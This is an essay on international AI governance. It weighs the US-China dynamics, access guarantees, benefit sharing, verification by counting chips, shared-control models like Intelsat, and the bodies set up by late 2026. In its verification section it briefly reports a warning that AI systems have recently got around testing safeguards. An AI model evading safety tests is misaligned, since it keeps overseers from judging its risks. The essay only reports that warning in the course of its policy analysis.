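Babic and Wong (2026) argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that AI competition is closer to a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating. They contrast it with the car duel in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, where two drivers speed towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. They argue that AI is different because one person's use of a model doesn't stop anyone else from using it, although a supplier can exclude people. They think the United States and China could both gain from trade in AI and from preventing mistakes,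 such as a military escalation based on an exaggerated view of the other side's strength.

The argument is incomplete because AI could be a prisoner's dilemma even if it isn't a game of chicken. The car duel is a game of chicken because a driver who knows that the other will keep going does better to swerve. The fact that many people can use AI at once doesn't rule out a prisoner's dilemma, because the first state to have a very powerful system might still gain a great deal by racing while its rival held back.

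Concern about relative gains can also turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt above, a state that races alone gets 3 and its rival gets 0. That outcome is worth 3 + 3k to the racing state under Grieco's formula, which is more than the 4 each state gets from holding back together if k exceeds one-third. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still race because each fears the other.

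Babic and Wong are right about accidents, because neither government gains from a war that starts by mistake. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

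Yet the United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the same meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The two governments seem to be in a stag hunt over accidents and something closer to a prisoner's dilemma over computing power. That supports the advice in *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), a Cambridge policy paper based on 714 documents from international organisations, to cooperate in one area at a time instead of waiting for agreement on broad principles.

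### Guaranteeing access and sharing benefits

Foreign users had no warning of the June 2026 access ban and no way to appeal. An access agreement could provide both. For example, the United States could promise a partner country that its hospitals, banks and power companies would keep their AI services for six months after any cutoff order, unless they broke agreed security rules. The supplier could also leave a copy of an older model in a data centre there, for the partner to switch on if the main service stopped.

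The US government and the leading AI companies would have to agree to any guarantee of access, and they would want something in return, such as electricity for data centres or a commitment to keep the technology from third countries. The US government could still break its promise in a crisis, and no foreign court could make it restore the service. A guarantee is therefore most useful to countries that could retaliate. Countries that could not retaliate would benefit from having a copy of the older model, because it would still work if the US cut off access.

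Some buyers also want to be able to cut off the supplier. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed Barbados should have a "kill switch" for foreign models in an emergency, and said it should be "a condition of the sale". She also agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, has little power to insist on such terms alone, but a group of small states buying together might be able to.

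An access agreement helps only those who can pay. Benefit sharing would give part of the gains from AI to people in other countries whether or not they buy access. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed one version, the "windfall clause", in which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits they later make.

Suppose a company promised 20% of its profits above 1% of world output. In a world economy of $120 trillion, the promise would apply to profits above $1.2 trillion. A company that earned $3 trillion would owe $360 billion, or about $500 for each of the roughly 700 million people in low-income countries. No company earns anywhere near that much today, so signing would cost little, but the promise would also do nothing for a country that is losing its call centres now. And a company that owed the money might be powerful enough to avoid paying,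 unless its home government had written the promise into law.

Governments could share the technology itself sooner, but this can spread misuse, as happened with nuclear energy. After President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953, the United States and its allies offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries. Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful use. India used that reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974.

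Giving users a model's parameters protects them from losing access, but leaves the supplier unable to prevent misuse. A reasonable compromise is for the supplier to host its newest models and hand over older ones once defenders have had time to fix the security flaws those models can find. The delay can be short because the best open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months, and withholding models older and weaker than those would protect almost nobody.

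### Paying for skills, power and data

Guaranteed access to AI does not help a clinic that has no electricity. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to help poorer countries use AI and check that it is safe. Participants at a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026 also called for regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

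This kind of help is the easiest to start because it requires only willing donors and recipients. The United States and China don't have to agree, and neither has reason to fear more productive farms in Malawi. They may even compete to help, as they did with aid during the Cold War.

The main objection is that donors may pay for the wrong things. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI considers data, and rules for managing it, the investment that countries can reuse most, but also the one that currently attracts the least money. The panel found that a country can adapt a language model at modest cost with an open model, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. Politicians may still favour data centres because they are more visible to the public than a clean set of crop records.

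Chips and data won't help much where people lack other necessities, such as electricity and teachers. Cheap HIV drugs reached most patients only after donors paid for them and nurses learned to manage treatment. An AI fund that could also pay for power lines and teachers would probably do more good than one restricted to computing, though it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary aid. If donors moved money from clinics to AI projects, poor countries could be worse off.

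International governance could begin with testing, which costs little. AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. A small team of local speakers can find these failures without training its own model, and developers everywhere could use the results.

### Common standards and verification

Domestic testing cannot protect a country from a dangerous system built elsewhere, so governments have looked for shared rules. In September 2026, leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published. They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating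 an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The signatories include Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but neither the United States nor China. This fits the theory that cooperation is easier among states that don't see each other as the main rival. A simpler explanation is that most of these countries have no frontier developer, so they would give up little by restricting frontier models. The new institution could not do its job without the United States and China.

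France took another route in November by bringing in companies. Six governments signed the first version of the Paris Call, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers would follow safety standards that national authorities recognise, and independent evaluators would check them.

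French President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call by 23 November. He wants countries to require companies to accept its principles before selling in their markets. If enough large markets took part, this would give the Paris Call some force even against companies whose own government refuses to join. Companies could respond by leaving smaller markets, which would cut people there off from the models that the rules were meant to make safe.

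Verification is the least settled part. The French text of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) lists verification among the areas where the participants agreed they urgently need results. The version on the Canadian prime minister's site has the same sentence without the word "verification".

Verifying an AI agreement would begin with counting chips. Sales records from the few companies that make advanced AI chips could show roughly how many each country has bought, and inspectors could compare those numbers with the chips in declared data centres. Large undeclared sites would be hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and show up in satellite images. Inspectors could then examine a data centre's records, or repeat a small part of a training run, to check that a developer had trained the model it declared.

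These methods would work better for large training runs than for small ones. A developer that learned to build the same model with a tenth of the chips could escape notice, and smuggled chips don't appear in sales records. A state could also comply with every rule and still release a dangerous model, because inspectors would have to rely on safety tests, and the September signatories warn that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards.

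The United States and China would also worry that an inspector who learns enough to verify a training run may learn how to copy it. A leader with a high k would rather have no agreement than help its rival catch up. Equipment that reports only whether a rule has been broken could reduce this problem, but both governments would have to trust the equipment.

A narrower agreement might be easier to reach. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, whose backers include more than 300 prominent figures and 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or Turing Awards, urges governments to agree on a few things that nobody may do with AI or let it do. A careful government would give up almost nothing by accepting a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, for example. But a rule everyone can accept may leave most dangerous development unrestricted.

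### Limiting a runaway lead

Safety standards alone wouldn't prevent domination. The leading state's AI systems could pass every safety test and still make it so strong that no other state could resist it. To prevent that, states would have to share control over the most powerful systems or agree to stop before any one of them could build such systems alone.

Researchers at Forethought have considered Intelsat as a model for shared control of advanced AI. In 1964 the United States, which was far ahead in communications satellites, founded Intelsat with other countries to own and run a satellite network together. An American company initially held about 61% of Intelsat, and the US share fell as other members used the network more. A similar AI project could guarantee members use of its models and a vote on major decisions. It could also require approval from a large majority before training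 a much stronger system.

The United States gained from Intelsat because a telephone satellite is more useful when more countries connect to it. The United States has less reason to share an AI project whose main value might be military. The Soviet Union also stayed out of Intelsat for decades and set up its own network. An AI project that left out China would not slow the race between China and the United States.

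Timing also matters, because rival governments are most likely to agree to share control while neither knows who will win. This is also when the danger seems most remote to voters. Suppose the United States and China each think they have an even chance of winning, and the winner would hold 90% of the world's power and the loser 10%. Each expects 50% on average from racing, and sharing control would give each 50% for certain, so a government that dislikes risk would share. If one government comes to believe its chance of winning is 90%, it expects 82% from racing and will refuse to share.

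Suppliers such as the Netherlands and Taiwan could refuse to sell more chips and chipmaking machines to a leading state unless it accepted limits, though this would take unusual courage. A joint project that succeeded and had no serious rival would also be dangerous, because it would hold the kind of power its members were trying to prevent. Its voting rules would therefore matter as much as whether it existed.

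### What governments had set up by late 2026

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue. The panel's 40 members assess evidence, somewhat as the UN's climate panel does. When the Assembly voted on their appointment in February 2026, only the United States and one other country voted against it. The panel published its second thematic brief in November. It can tell governments what is known about AI, but it has no power to inspect companies or issue orders.

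The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026. The General Assembly set it up as a place to discuss cooperation and exchange experience, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. It therefore doesn't write binding rules. Its clearest achievement so far is attendance, since Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. American and Chinese officials split along familiar lines, with the Americans warning that heavy regulation would hold back discoveries and the Chinese presenting cheap open models as a public good.

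Governments have also met at a series of AI summits outside the UN. Al Jundi's *86 Nations Call for Safe and Trustworthy AI at India Summit* reports that 86 countries and two international organisations signed a declaration in Delhi in February 2026 calling for "safe, robust and trustworthy" AI and for sharing its benefits fairly. The United States and China both signed, which was easy to do because the declaration is voluntary. At the same summit, the Trump administration said it opposed centralised regulation of AI, according to Common Dreams (2026).

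At a summit that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November, Guterres called on states to start negotiating a framework for managing AI risks and to finish within a year. The framework would cover shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models. Participants also called for more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. None of this binds a government or puts money into the proposed fund, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to continue pressing governments to act.

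Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that President Trump, in Shenzhen four days before the summit, rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety. China has less to lose from Xi's position, because rules that slowed frontier AI development would slow American companies most. Still, other governments can hold China to Xi's public call for cooperation.

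China has turned its 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization into a treaty. Twenty-nine countries signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and more joined soon after. A council of members will make decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. The organisation's priorities are training and access for developing countries, matching countries that need AI with those that supply it, and supporting the UN's work.

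The organisation isn't yet fully operational. China became the first of its 38 founding members to approve the treaty only in November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). At the Shanghai conference where the organisation made its debut, developing countries were also offered 5,000 places on AI training courses (Tsinghua CISS, 2026). If the 134 members of the Group of 77, the UN's main group of developing countries, shared them equally, each would get about 37, which could help a small ministry but wouldn't change how a whole economy uses AI.

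SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* raises the concern that members with little technology of their own may adopt Chinese standards. They could then find it expensive to switch suppliers. But membership hasn't forced countries to take sides so far. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa joined WAICO and also signed the September call for control of frontier models.

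The United States offers to sell AI to other countries rather than offering them membership in an organisation. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Groups of companies propose the packages, and the government helps the groups it selects with financing and export licences. In February 2026 the administration announced a plan to send technically skilled Peace Corps volunteers to help partner countries use American AI.

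The largest early deliveries of American AI hardware to developing regions have depended on individual licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed one company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Those are rich buyers with cheap energy. Kenya can't pay for computing on that scale, and export loans would add to its debts. If Kenya bought an American package, a later US government could still change the licence terms.
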